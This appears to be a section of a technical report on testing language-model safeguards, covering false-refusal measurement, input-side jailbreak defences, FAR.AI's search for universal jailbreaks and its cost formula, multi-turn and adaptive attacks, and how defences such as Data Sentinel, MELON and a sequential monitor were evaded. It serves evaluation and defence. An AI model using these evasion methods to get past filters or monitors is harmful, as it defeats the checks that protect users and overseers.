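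Jailbreaks and false refusals have to be measured on the same version of the system with the same settings. If a developer measures jailbreaks with a strict threshold and false refusals with a loose one, the results don't show that any single configuration achieves both rates.

The harmless set should include both ordinary requests and requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard-1K are public sets of the second kind, and *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) draws 1,569 harmless requests from them. That is enough to measure a false refusal rate of 1%, which would produce about 16 refusals, but not a rate of 0.1%, which would produce one or two. Piet and colleagues used 19,650 harmless requests to measure rates as low as 0.1%. How low the rate has to be depends on how much false refusals harm the developer.

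### Six defences against public prompts

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested whether six published defences stop prompts that anyone can find on a forum. They collected 100 jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources and added some of their own. They ran the tests on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters and assumed an attacker who does not know which defence is in place. All six defences work on the input side, by altering or screening what the user sends.

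Most of these defences were designed for automated attacks such as GCG, which add a string of odd characters to the request, but the public jailbreaks were mostly fluent stories and role-plays. The table gives the share of the 100 prompts that succeeded, averaged over the six models. For Semantic Smoothing, the share is of 200 conversations per model.

| Defence | What it does | What it assumes about the attack | Success rate |
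|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | Scrambles some characters in ten copies and takes a majority vote | It depends on a short, fragile string | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-Check | Deletes text from the end and screens what is left | It sits at the end of the prompt | 13.2% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Hides 30% of the text and has the model fill the gaps | It disappears when the text is restored | 10.7% |
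| Semantic Smoothing | Rewords the prompt seven times and takes a vote | It does not survive rewording | 16.0% |
| Perplexity filtering | Flags text that a language model finds improbable | It looks unlike ordinary writing | 11.5% |

None of these assumptions held. Erase-and-Check had the same success rate whether it deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, because a role-play has no separate harmful text at the end to remove. The perplexity test flagged none of the 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks. Rewording a prompt preserves its meaning, which is what these jailbreaks rely on.

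The averages depend almost entirely on two models. Without any defence, four of the six refused all 100 prompts, so no defence could improve on their score. Microsoft's Phi-4 complied with 24 prompts and IBM's Granite 4.1 with 56. Self-Denoised Smoothing halved Granite's compliance rate to 28%, a drop that is unlikely to be chance, but Phi-4's rose to 36%.

Pratap and colleagues also argue that defences can make models less safe, because 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defence did worse than the undefended model, but the evidence for this is weaker. The biggest rise was Phi-4's under SmoothLLM, from 24% to 38% (*p* ≈ 0.03), and chance alone would produce about one result like that among 30 comparisons. Five of the 11 rises, including one of 11 percentage points, came with Erase-and-Check or perplexity filtering, which only screen prompts and so have no obvious way of making a model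 more willing to comply. Random variation or a quirk of the set-up is a more likely explanation.

The sixth defence, Sequential Monitors, reads the whole conversation after each turn and is supposed to stop it once the harmful purpose emerges. Pratap and colleagues, who had to supply their own stopping rule, tested it on 6,000 conversations that split a harmful request into four innocent-looking turns. The attack succeeded in 2,526 conversations, and the monitor raised no alarm in 2,220 of those (87.9%). The researchers did not run the same conversations without a defence, so it is unknown how much the monitor helped. But the attack succeeded in 75.7% of conversations with DeepSeek-R1, which had refused every single-turn prompt. A test at the lowest tier should therefore include public multi-turn attacks, which an opportunistic attacker can copy as easily as a single prompt.

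The audit itself did not test the defences on ordinary harmless requests. The monitor's reported false-positive rate of 15.1% comes from failed attacks, so it does not measure how often the defences refuse harmless requests.

### Why copied prompts lose force

Copied prompts tend to stop working because providers can add widely circulated jailbreaks to the training examples for their models or filters. Timm and colleagues therefore expected exact copies to be weak, and mostly reworded ideas from public jailbreaks. A filter may learn to recognise the name DAN and the sentences that usually accompany it, but miss the same trick with a different character and story.

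On a fixed test set, the score rises with each patch even if the defence has not become more general. After enough patches, the test measures only whether the provider has seen these prompts.

Piet and colleagues kept a jailbreak detector fixed while the attacks changed. The detector, trained on the first month of data, missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. A tester who kept using jailbreaks from the first month would still have reported about 0.2%. The attacks changed gradually enough that retraining the detector weekly on its own classifications kept misses at about 0.3%, which suggests that most newly popular jailbreaks resembled earlier ones. These figures describe one detector in 2023, so they don't show how fast a collection of jailbreaks ages now.

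### Common errors and how to spot them

If the prompts are too old, success rates will be near zero even with the filter switched off. The tester should therefore run the collection against the bare model too, if she has access to it. If the bare model refuses everything, as four of the models in Pratap's audit did, the test cannot show whether the filter works. She should also break the results down by date, because an overall average would not reveal that a safeguard stops every jailbreak from last year but only a fifth of those from last month.

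A filter that has seen public prompts in training will do much better on them than on new ones. Young tested ten filters on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best overall, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. However, about 500 of the public prompts were harmless, against 10 of the new ones, so any filter that lets nearly everything through scores higher on the public set. LlamaGuard-3-8B's score fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, but Young's figures imply that it blocked roughly a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. By the same calculation, Qwen3Guard-8B's blocking rate did fall, from about 90% of the harmful public prompts to at most 36% of the harmful new ones.

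Even that fall does not prove that Qwen3Guard had trained on the public prompts, as Young acknowledges. The new prompts were also harder. In one, somebody claiming to work for a vendor asks how to get access to the vendor database, a request that a reasonable filter might let through. A fairer comparison would pair each public jailbreak with a fresh version that uses the same idea and makes the same harmful request. Any gap between the filter's results on the two sets would then be due to the wording. The fresh versions have to stay private, or they will end up in training data too.

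The third error, which Rando and colleagues describe, is counting every non-refusal as a success. Testers often check answers for phrases such as "I can't help" and record a success if none appears. Nguyen and colleagues scored attacks that translate requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The attacks succeeded on 96.0% of requests by keyword matching, but on only 2.7% by the judge that scored specificity and convincingness. On one model, 31 of the 50 answers that the researchers reviewed only translated the request back into English. For instance, when asked for a letter falsely accusing somebody to their employer, the model replied with a sentence restating the request.

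*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) includes a dataset of 330 answers to jailbreaks, none of them refusals. People judged only 73 of them to be successful attacks, so counting every non-refusal as a success would have overstated the number more than fourfold. Automated judges do better, but their accuracy varies. On the same answers, the judge from the benchmark JailbreakBench was wrong about 35% of the successes it reported. JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores each one, counted 3.9% of the failed attacks as successes.

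Repeated attempts amplify a judge's mistakes, because one wrong verdict in ten tries is enough to count a refused request as answered. If a judge wrongly marks 2% of failed attempts as successes, and its errors are independent, it will report a success on about 18% of the requests that the model refused ten times. At this tier, checking the apparent successes by hand is usually quick. Timm's baseline produced 17 from 14,400 answers, and a person can read those 17 in an afternoon. The reviewer should also read a sample of the apparent failures, since Timm's automated checks missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks that human reviewers found in a separate sample.

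## Testing against systematic probing and pricing it

A determined attacker keeps trying after the published prompts fail. To imitate one, the tester has to make many varied attempts and then use the results to estimate how an attacker would fare with more or fewer attempts. The tester can then price those attempts, so that a developer can compare the cost of the attack with the budget in the attacker specification.

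### What repetition does

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 1%, that chance is about 10% after ten attempts, 63% after 100 and 99% after 500.

Attempts on a language model are often not independent, partly because some requests are more likely to succeed than others. Suppose a model always answers one harmful request in a hundred and never answers the other 99. The average attempt succeeds 1% of the time, but making 100 attempts at each request still succeeds on only 1% of requests, whereas independent attempts would succeed on about 63%. The formula also overestimates the attacker's success when rewordings of a request tend to fail together or when the attacker's accounts are closed. It underestimates success when the attacker learns from earlier attempts.

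In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li measured how much an attacker's memory helps. They had language models attack other models in three scenarios, with up to 15 attempts per battle. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 battles, while those without this history won none. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the defender may have approved code that the attacker had repaired, but even 11 wins against none would be very unlikely to occur by chance. The experiment doesn't show whether memory helped the attackers learn from the replies or only avoid repeating themselves.

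### What a run of failures shows

If every attempt fails, the true success rate may be zero or just low. By the rule of three, after *n* independent failures one can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 3/*n*. After 300 failures, the rate is probably below 1%. The rule comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for *p*, which gives about 3/*n* because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3.

An attacker with a 1% success rate who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A tester who also makes 300 attempts and sees them all fail can't confidently rule out a success rate that high. To show with 95% confidence that the attacker would succeed at most 5% of the time, the tester needs about 58 times as many attempts as the attacker, all of them failures. For an attacker who makes 500 attempts at each request, that is about 29,000 attempts per request. Hardly anyone will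 pay for that, so testers at this tier need better attacks as well as more attempts.

The rule also covers only attempts of the kind that the tester made. Three hundred failed role-plays reveal nothing about requests in another language.

### FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks

Timm and colleagues ran the largest public search of this kind, using the same four models and 360 requests as in their plain-request baseline. They collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly from public sources. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, for example inside a role-play or an unfinished document. Another 21 add something to the attack, 17 change its form, for instance by encoding it, and 6 follow up on the model's first answer. They can be combined in more than 100 million ways.

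The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500 from techniques that usually work. Each combination then went through three stages, separately for each model and each of the five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking):

1. The combination had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests in the domain.
2. It then had to succeed on at least 12 of 24 new requests.
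3. Finally, it had to succeed on at least 75% of all 72 requests in the domain, which is 54. Timm's team counted it as a universal jailbreak if it did.

Testing in stages saves money while discarding few effective combinations. A combination that truly works on 75% of requests has a 97% chance of passing the first stage, compared with 11% for one that works on 25%. The table shows how many combinations were universal in at least one domain.

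| Model | Random search (1,000 combinations) | Expert's choices (500 combinations) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert's pool was half the size, so comparing counts understates how much expertise helped. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The expert did not tune the combinations to any model. They succeeded most in the same domains as the random ones (rank correlation 0.93), so experience made the known weak points easier to exploit but didn't reveal new ones.

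FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), adds the results of the two searches together and reports 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini. Each is a different combination of techniques, but many share techniques, so a provider would not have to fix 448 separate weaknesses.

The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are also limited evidence. When 1,000 randomly chosen combinations all fail, the rule of three implies that probably fewer than 0.3% of all combinations are universal, but in a pool of 100 million that could still be almost 300,000.

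Random search also found no universal biological jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or Gemini. Strong filters are a likely reason, since both providers' interfaces rejected more than 80% of plain biological requests before the model answered. The automated judge may also have contributed, because in the validation sample it missed 20 of the 60 biological answers that human reviewers counted as jailbreaks. If it missed a third of successes for every technique, one that worked on every biological request would score only 67% and fail the 75% bar. The misses cannot have been spread that evenly, because the expert's combinations included ten universal biological jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. Still, finding no universal jailbreak in biology is weaker evidence than finding none in hacking, where the judge missed only 11% of successes.

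Timm's team tested these models in June and July 2026, and there seems to be no later edition of the full report. Newer models may do better. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, and F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, a security vendor's own index, places Grok 4.7 third. Neither used FAR.AI's method, so they don't show how newer models would do against the same search.

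### What a universal jailbreak costs

The simplest price is an average: what FAR.AI spent on random search against a model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. It comes to $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which implies total spending of about $3,700 and $5,000. However, an attacker needs only one jailbreak and can stop as soon as he has it. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the expected cost of finding one:

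expected cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × redundancy

In symbols, this is *c* × [*K*₁ + *s*(*K* − *K*₁)] × *V*/Σ*w* × *R*. A candidate is one combination of techniques, and the attacker works through candidates in random order.

The price per attempt, *c*, is what the provider charges for the model's input and output text, averaged over the candidates.

The attacker first tries each candidate on *K*₁ = 8 requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. He tests each survivor on 95 more, for a total of *K* = 103. If a share *s* of candidates survives, the average candidate takes 8 + 95*s* attempts.

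The number 103 comes from a standard calculation of sample size. The attacker wants to distinguish a technique that works on 75% of requests from one that works on 85%. He accepts a 5% risk of approving a technique that is only at 75%, and wants an 80% chance of approving one that is at 85%. The smallest sample that achieves both is

*K* = [(1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.10]² ≈ 102.6,

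which rounds up to 103. The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to 5% and 80%.

FAR.AI's pass mark is lower than this calculation requires. To keep the risk at 5%, the attacker would have to require 85 successes out of 103, but under the formula a candidate passes with 78. A technique with a true success rate of 75% would reach 78 nearly half the time. The prices are therefore for jailbreaks somewhat less reliable than the 5% suggests.

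The attacker tries *V*/Σ*w* candidates on average, where *V* is the size of the pool and *w* is each candidate's chance of passing both the screen and the full test. Σ*w* is the number of candidates expected to pass. If 20 out of 1,000 are expected to pass, the attacker tries 50 on average. In calculating *w*, Timm's team treats candidates that succeeded on half the requests or fewer as worthless, and those that succeeded on more than 90% as fully reliable.

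Redundancy, *R*, corrects for jailbreaks that resemble each other. The overlap between two candidates is the number of techniques they share divided by the number that appear in either, leaving out any that every candidate uses. Suppose a pool contains two equally good jailbreaks that each use three techniques, two of which they share. Their overlap is 2/4, and *R* is 1.5. If they shared no techniques, *R* would be 1.

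This last term is hard to justify as part of an expected cost. If 2% of the pool works, an attacker who picks candidates at random and stops at the first success tries 50 on average, whether or not the working ones are alike. The correction can also be far too large. If all 100 candidates in a pool worked and each pair overlapped by 0.1, the first attempt would succeed, yet the formula would multiply the cost by 10.9. *R* is better understood as a penalty for counting the same weakness several times, which makes sense when comparing models but overstates one attacker's expected cost.

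In an invented example, an attempt costs $0.02, 5% of candidates survive the screen, the attacker tries 50 candidates on average, and redundancy is 1.5. Each candidate takes an average of 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 attempts, so the expected cost is $0.02 × 12.75 × 50 × 1.5, or about $19. Without the screen, each candidate would take all 103 attempts and the cost would be about $155. The screen saves money because the attacker gives up early on the 95% of candidates that hardly work.

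The $19 is an average, and an attacker's actual cost depends heavily on luck. About 6% of attackers would succeed within the first three candidates and half within the first 35, while about 5% would still be searching after 148.

These are the real estimates for an attacker who screens:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | none found | $136 | $164 | $206 |
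| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | none found | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found | none found | none found | none found | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found | none found | none found | none found | none found |

Without the screen, the price of a hacking jailbreak would rise to $954 for Grok and $6,200 for Gemini. The ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting Timm's team tried, so it is more trustworthy than the dollar figures.

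These estimates are easy to confuse with the averages. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 for Grok 4.5 in hacking, but that is an average over all the jailbreaks found, with no correction for overlap. The expected cost of finding one such jailbreak is $206. FAR.AI also claims that $58 bought an attack that worked "across every domain we tested". If that means a universal jailbreak, the claim is wrong, because the $58 is for a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

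Where the search found nothing, Σ*w* is close to zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm's team replaced the sum with 3, following the rule of three, and reported a cost of more than $14,200. This figure is the same for every model and domain without a finding, even though the formula depends on each model's prices. It also hardly changes when the screen grows from 1 request to 30, which should make failed candidates much more expensive. The figure is therefore safer to treat as a common cut-off than as an estimate for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

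### What the price leaves out

The attacker in these estimates already has FAR.AI's toolkit, including the techniques, the software that combines them and a way to judge the answers. Someone starting from nothing has to build all that or find a substitute. If that work took a skilled person 40 hours at $50 an hour, the labour in the invented example would cost $2,000, about a hundred times as much as the attempts. The formula also leaves out the cost of replacing closed accounts. FAR.AI therefore presents its figures as a relative measure of difficulty, not as what an attacker would pay.

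Another way to account for labour and skill is to use a rating instead of a dollar figure. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a scheme that scores jailbreaks from 0 to 3 on how easy they are to discover, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. Such a score can reflect skill as well as money, but a developer cannot compare it with an attacker's budget.

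The real price is also lower because Timm's team left out attacks that adapt to the target, which would have cost too much to run on so many combinations. The team acknowledges that these attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, so Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were not tested against the attacks most likely to defeat them. The search therefore imitates the variety of attacks a determined attacker would try, but not how the attacker would learn from the results.

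The team also did not check whether the answers were correct. A jailbreak can make a model less capable, which researchers call the jailbreak tax, and a wrong recipe gives an attacker no uplift. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers should not rely on this effect. It covers 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using harmless biology questions in place of dangerous ones. The tax shrank as models became more capable, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost very little capability when given the most time to think. Some loss remained on tasks that need a lot of reasoning. Most of the 28 jailbreaks would not get past the filters on current products, so the result concerns what an attacker gains from a successful jailbreak, not how often jailbreaks succeed.

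A developer can still use such prices if she keeps these limits in mind. Suppose her specification gives the attacker $5,000 to spend on the model. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would fail by a wide margin in every domain but biology, even if the true price were several times FAR.AI's estimate. But she could not conclude that the other two models would pass just because $14,200 is more than $5,000, since the attacker might spend the money on a method that learns.

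### Attackers that learn from refusals

The main experiment in *Adaptive Adversaries* shows how much a tester can miss by stopping after one attempt. Jain and colleagues wrote 21 scenarios in which a model has an ordinary office task, such as assessing a vendor or drafting replies to customers, and the attacker controls part of the text it reads. Despite the title, the attacking models count as determined attackers rather than adaptive ones in this report's terms. The test software gave them feedback on whether each attempt had succeeded, which real attackers may not get.

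| Defender | Success in the first round | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

These are shares of 315 battles per defender, from the revised paper. The abstract on the website of ICML, the machine learning conference that accepted it, gives slightly higher figures for 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%. The numbers depend on what counts as a breach. Successes rise from 108 to 152 out of 945 when the check also covers protected text elsewhere in the answer.

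Repetition alone could explain much of the increase. With a 1% chance of success in each round, 15 independent rounds would give a 14% chance of at least one success, not far from Gemini's 16.8%. The evidence that learning matters comes from the experiment comparing attackers with and without memory, which covers only three scenarios. Whether or not learning matters, a test that scored only the first round would have recorded no successful attacks on two of the models. The success rate was still rising at round 15, so an attacker who continued longer would probably have succeeded more often.

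The defending model started a new conversation for each attempt, as it would with an attacker who keeps opening new chats. In another experiment, Jain's team let the defender remember earlier rounds, and attackers won 17 of 54 battles instead of 31. A tester who does all the probing in a single conversation may therefore underestimate an attacker who keeps starting new ones.

The results also depend on the attacking model. Claude Opus 4.6 won 14–21% of its battles as an attacker, depending on the defender, while GPT-5.4 won only 3–7%. Together, the three attacking models found about twice as many different successful inputs as the best one alone, though they fought three times as many battles. A weak attacking model can make a defence look strong, and some models refuse to write certain attacks.

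Cisco found a similar gap in 15 commercial models, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). Against GPT-5.4, a few per cent of single prompts succeeded, compared with nearly 25% of attacks spread over several turns. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rate rose from about 18% to 73%. But Amazon's three Nova models resisted the longer attacks better than the single prompts. If each longer attack had begun with one of the single prompts and only added to it, the longer attacks would have succeeded at least as often. The two tests must therefore have used different attacks, so the gap does not measure the effect of persistence alone. Results also depended on settings, as turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode cut its rate for longer attacks by more than 40 percentage points.

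Results for newer models vary just as widely. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that measures how often hidden instructions in a document or web page take over a model within 15 attacks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the rate was 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for an open-weight model from Nvidia. Gray Swan (2026) also tests models privately for AI developers, but says it pays for the public tests itself and controls the findings.

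### Hundreds of harmful answers from a model that held

Claude Fable 5 did much worse in a study using attacks that learn. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested it and Claude Opus 4.8, and later added the newer Fable 5.1. The study used 7,826 harmful requests from ten categories, ranging from insults and medical advice to hacking and child safety. An open-weight model without safeguards wrote most of the attacks, with no human expert involved. Franco counted an answer as harmful if at least four of five judge models from different companies rated it harmful.

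| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search: write several versions, develop the most promising | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Rewriting: revise the request after each refusal | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| Persuasion: one persuasive framing, no feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises: codes, templates and standard role-plays | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| Harmful answers in total | 1,315 | 620 | 1,282 |

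The rates are shares of attack runs, and a run of tree search or rewriting can include many prompts. The rewriting runs covered only part of the requests. Fixed disguises almost never worked, even though Franco tried them nearly 47,000 times on each of the two older models. A developer who tested only fixed disguises would have missed nearly all of the problem.

The success rates depend heavily on the judges. One of the five judged only 20% of the answers harmful, while the others judged 58–67% harmful. If Franco had required all five to agree, Fable 5's rate for tree search and persuasion together would have fallen from 2.72% to 0.82%. No one has checked a large sample by hand. The rates also miss some harmful answers, because the judges saw only those that an automated scorer had already flagged.

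Franco argues that further effort gains the attacker little, because most successes came early. In one count, tree search succeeded 477 times against Fable 5, and 247 of those successes came at the first step. The final panel confirmed 393 successes. But the search had only three steps, so it can't show what an attacker would achieve at the tenth or fiftieth.

He also suggests that Fable 5 resists tree search no better than Opus 4.8 when it answers. Fable 5 returned an empty response to 44% of the tree-search and persuasion attacks, and Opus to 9%. Among the tree-search runs that got an answer, the success rate was 9.7% against Fable 5 and 10.1% against Opus. This comparison is not quite fair to Fable 5, because it gives no credit for any attacks its filter blocked. If those were the most dangerous ones, the remaining attacks are also not the same set that Opus answered.

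Fable 5.1 did worse than its predecessor against tree search and persuasion combined, at 8.19% compared with 2.72%. Franco used a newer attacking model against it, which may account for some of the difference. He considers the direction of the difference reliable, but not its size.

Franco obtained 620 harmful answers from the same model for which Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak, mainly because the two studies counted different things. Franco counted every harmful answer, even if the attack worked on only one request, while Timm's team counted a technique only if it worked on 75% of the requests in a domain. A technique that works on 5% of requests would have about one chance in 2,700 of getting past the first stage of FAR.AI's search, so a model can give hundreds of harmful answers without having a universal jailbreak. The amount of testing does not explain the difference,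 since that first stage alone included 60,000 attacks on each model (1,500 combinations on 40 requests), about as many as Franco's 66,000 runs on Fable 5.

The studies also covered different subjects. Timm's team asked only about weapons and hacking, where Anthropic's filter rejected every plain request. In Franco's study, just 6 of Fable 5's 620 harmful answers were about hacking. Far more came from categories that Timm's team did not test, such as discrimination and insults (182) or medical, legal and financial advice and psychological manipulation (107). Both studies found Fable 5 hard to break on hacking, the one subject they both clearly cover.

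The results for Opus 4.8 show that subject matter is not the whole explanation. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for this model either, but Franco's tree search succeeded on 11.4% of hacking requests and his rewriting attack on 18.5%. It probably helped that his attacks, unlike FAR.AI's, could react to refusals. Both rates are still far below 75%, and each success may have needed a different prompt.

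The number of answers an attacker needs determines which result matters more. Someone who wants one piece of ransomware can stop after a single success, so Franco's rates matter more, and for Opus 4.8 they are worrying. Someone who wants to build a weapon may need dozens of answers about different steps. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's tests of leading models, Davies describes universal jailbreaks as a way to carry out harmful processes that take many interactions with a model. Without one, the attacker has to find a new way past the safeguards at almost every step. If each step independently had a 10% chance of success, the attacker would complete all ten steps of a ten-step process about once in ten billion tries, although repeating failed steps would improve the odds.

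## Testing against attackers who know the defence

A fixed set of attacks contains only those that people had tried before the tester collected the set. An adaptive attacker studies the defence before choosing an attack, so a defence that stops every attack in the set can still fail against this attacker.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues show that a fixed set of attacks may reveal little about a defence. They tested GPT-5 Mini, with no added defence, as an agent that carries out tasks using tools such as email. A standard attack from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for agents, never succeeded, but an automated attacker that revised its attempts succeeded in 75% of cases. A developer who put a useless filter in front of this model and ran only the standard attack would therefore have measured a perfect score.

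That attacker gained from persistence, which determined-tier tests already cover. An attacker who knows the defence has a further advantage that tests with uninformed attackers cannot measure.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In an 1883 essay on military ciphers, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can change a key in minutes, but it cannot easily replace a system that all its clerks have learned. Security engineers call this requirement Kerckhoffs's principle and apply it well beyond ciphers.

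For a language model, the principle means assuming that the attacker knows how the safeguards work. An attacker who knows everything about a good cipher except the key still has to guess the key. Most safety filters have no equivalent of a key, so an attacker who knows which features a filter reacts to may already know enough to evade it.

Two of the defences that Nasr's team tested use a secret. One of them, Data Sentinel, asks a checking model to repeat a secret word while it reads a suspicious text, and treats the text as safe if the model repeats the word. The team's automated attacker got past this check in every case. Keeping the word secret did not help, because the attacker's text only had to leave the checking model able to repeat the word, whatever it was.

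MELON runs the agent a second time with a hidden dummy request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions. On Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, the automated attacker succeeded in 76% of cases without knowing about MELON and in 95% with full knowledge of it. Keeping MELON secret therefore lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points, but most attacks still succeeded. A developer who tests only with uninformed attackers measures the combined effect of the safeguard and its secrecy, and attackers may later learn how the safeguard works.

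### Running the test

Testers should have the same knowledge that the specification gives the attacker. In the frontier-model example, the adaptive attacker has a full written description of the design but no code or weights, so the testers should receive that description. It should cover what each filter examines, how the filters fit together and how the developer trained the model to refuse. Nasr's team gave some of its automated attackers the methods section of each defence's paper, and it urges companies to tell human testers about every defence in the system.

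Developers can also give testers more information than a real attacker would have, to make up for the testers having less time. When Nasr's team tested filters, the attacker saw the filter's score for each attempt as well as its verdict. Most real attackers would have to estimate such scores from refusals. A developer who gives testers extra information should record that the simulated attacker was better informed than the one in the specification.

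The budget should include hours of skilled work as well as attempts and computing, because much of the work at this tier is designing the attack. More attempts with a single method may add little. The team's automated search could make 800 attempts at each task, but its success rate usually levelled off after 100 to 200. When a method levels off, the tester should spend the rest of the budget on a different one.

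The test itself can follow four steps:

1. Run the attack with the safeguard switched off, as with copied attacks, to check that it works at all.
2. Adapt the attack to one part of the defence, and check that it gets past that part.
3. Run it against the whole system.
4. If it fails, find out which part stopped it and redesign the attack.

Testing the parts separately matters because one strong safeguard can hide a weakness in another. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) make this point in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, which sets out the views of a team at the data company Scale AI.

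Testers can stop when they achieve the aim in the specification, such as finding a universal jailbreak for biological questions. If the developer then repairs the defence, the testers have to start again, because an attacker would study the repaired version too. If they haven't achieved the aim, they should continue until the budget runs out, and never stop just because their first attack design failed.

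Nasr's team advises academics to try to break their own defences, since designers are well placed to know the weak points. But designers have a reason to stop testing early, so someone else should try to break the defences too.

### Twelve published defences

Nasr's team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences. It tested two against jailbreaks and ten against prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that a model reads, such as an email or a web page. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, and the team checked the successes by hand.

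The team also ran AgentDojo's standard attack against eight of the defences, so the two kinds of test can be compared. The results below are shares of attack tasks. The agent was Gemini 2.5 Pro in every row except MetaSecAlign. The last column counts only tasks on which the new attack succeeded.

| Defence | What it does | Standard attack | New attack | Median attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
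| None | | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign | Retrains a model to resist injections | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Protect AI | Filters text | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PromptGuard | Filters text | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | Filters text (Google's proprietary product) | 28% | 90% | 22 |
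| PIGuard | Filters text | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 0% | 89% | 20 |

The MetaSecAlign paper had reported an attack success rate of 2%. The new attacks succeeded at least as often against the other four defences as they did against MetaSecAlign. They succeeded on 98% of harmful requests against RPO, which adds a protective instruction to the prompt. They succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, which both retrain the model, and against Data Sentinel.

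None of the twelve defences was robust, but some had an effect. PIGuard lowered the attack success rate by 26 to 39 percentage points on the four models tested, and on Gemini an attacker typically needed 46 attempts instead of 13. However, Gemini completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, down from 74%. The team also concludes that prompt-based defences add no robustness. That fits the results on three of the four models, but on GPT-5 Mini the attack success rate was 47% with Spotlighting, a prompt-based defence, and 75% without it. Part of that difference may be due to chance, because single runs of the search vary a lot.

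The twelve defences do not represent every kind. The study left out designs in which the agent settles its plan before reading any untrusted text, because the attack would fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Such designs suit only a limited set of tasks. The study also did not test the complete safeguards that a frontier developer puts around dangerous biology, so its attack success rates do not apply to them.

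### Human and automated attackers

The team also held a competition with $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people took part in 40 challenges, trying to plant instructions that would mislead an agent. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but did not know whether a defence was active. In this report's terms they were determined attackers, although the paper presents the competition as part of an adaptive evaluation. According to the paper, the entrants beat every challenge. They produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

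At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the search had only one run.

The gap is smaller for individuals. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. This comparison is still uneven, because people chose how much effort to put into each scenario.

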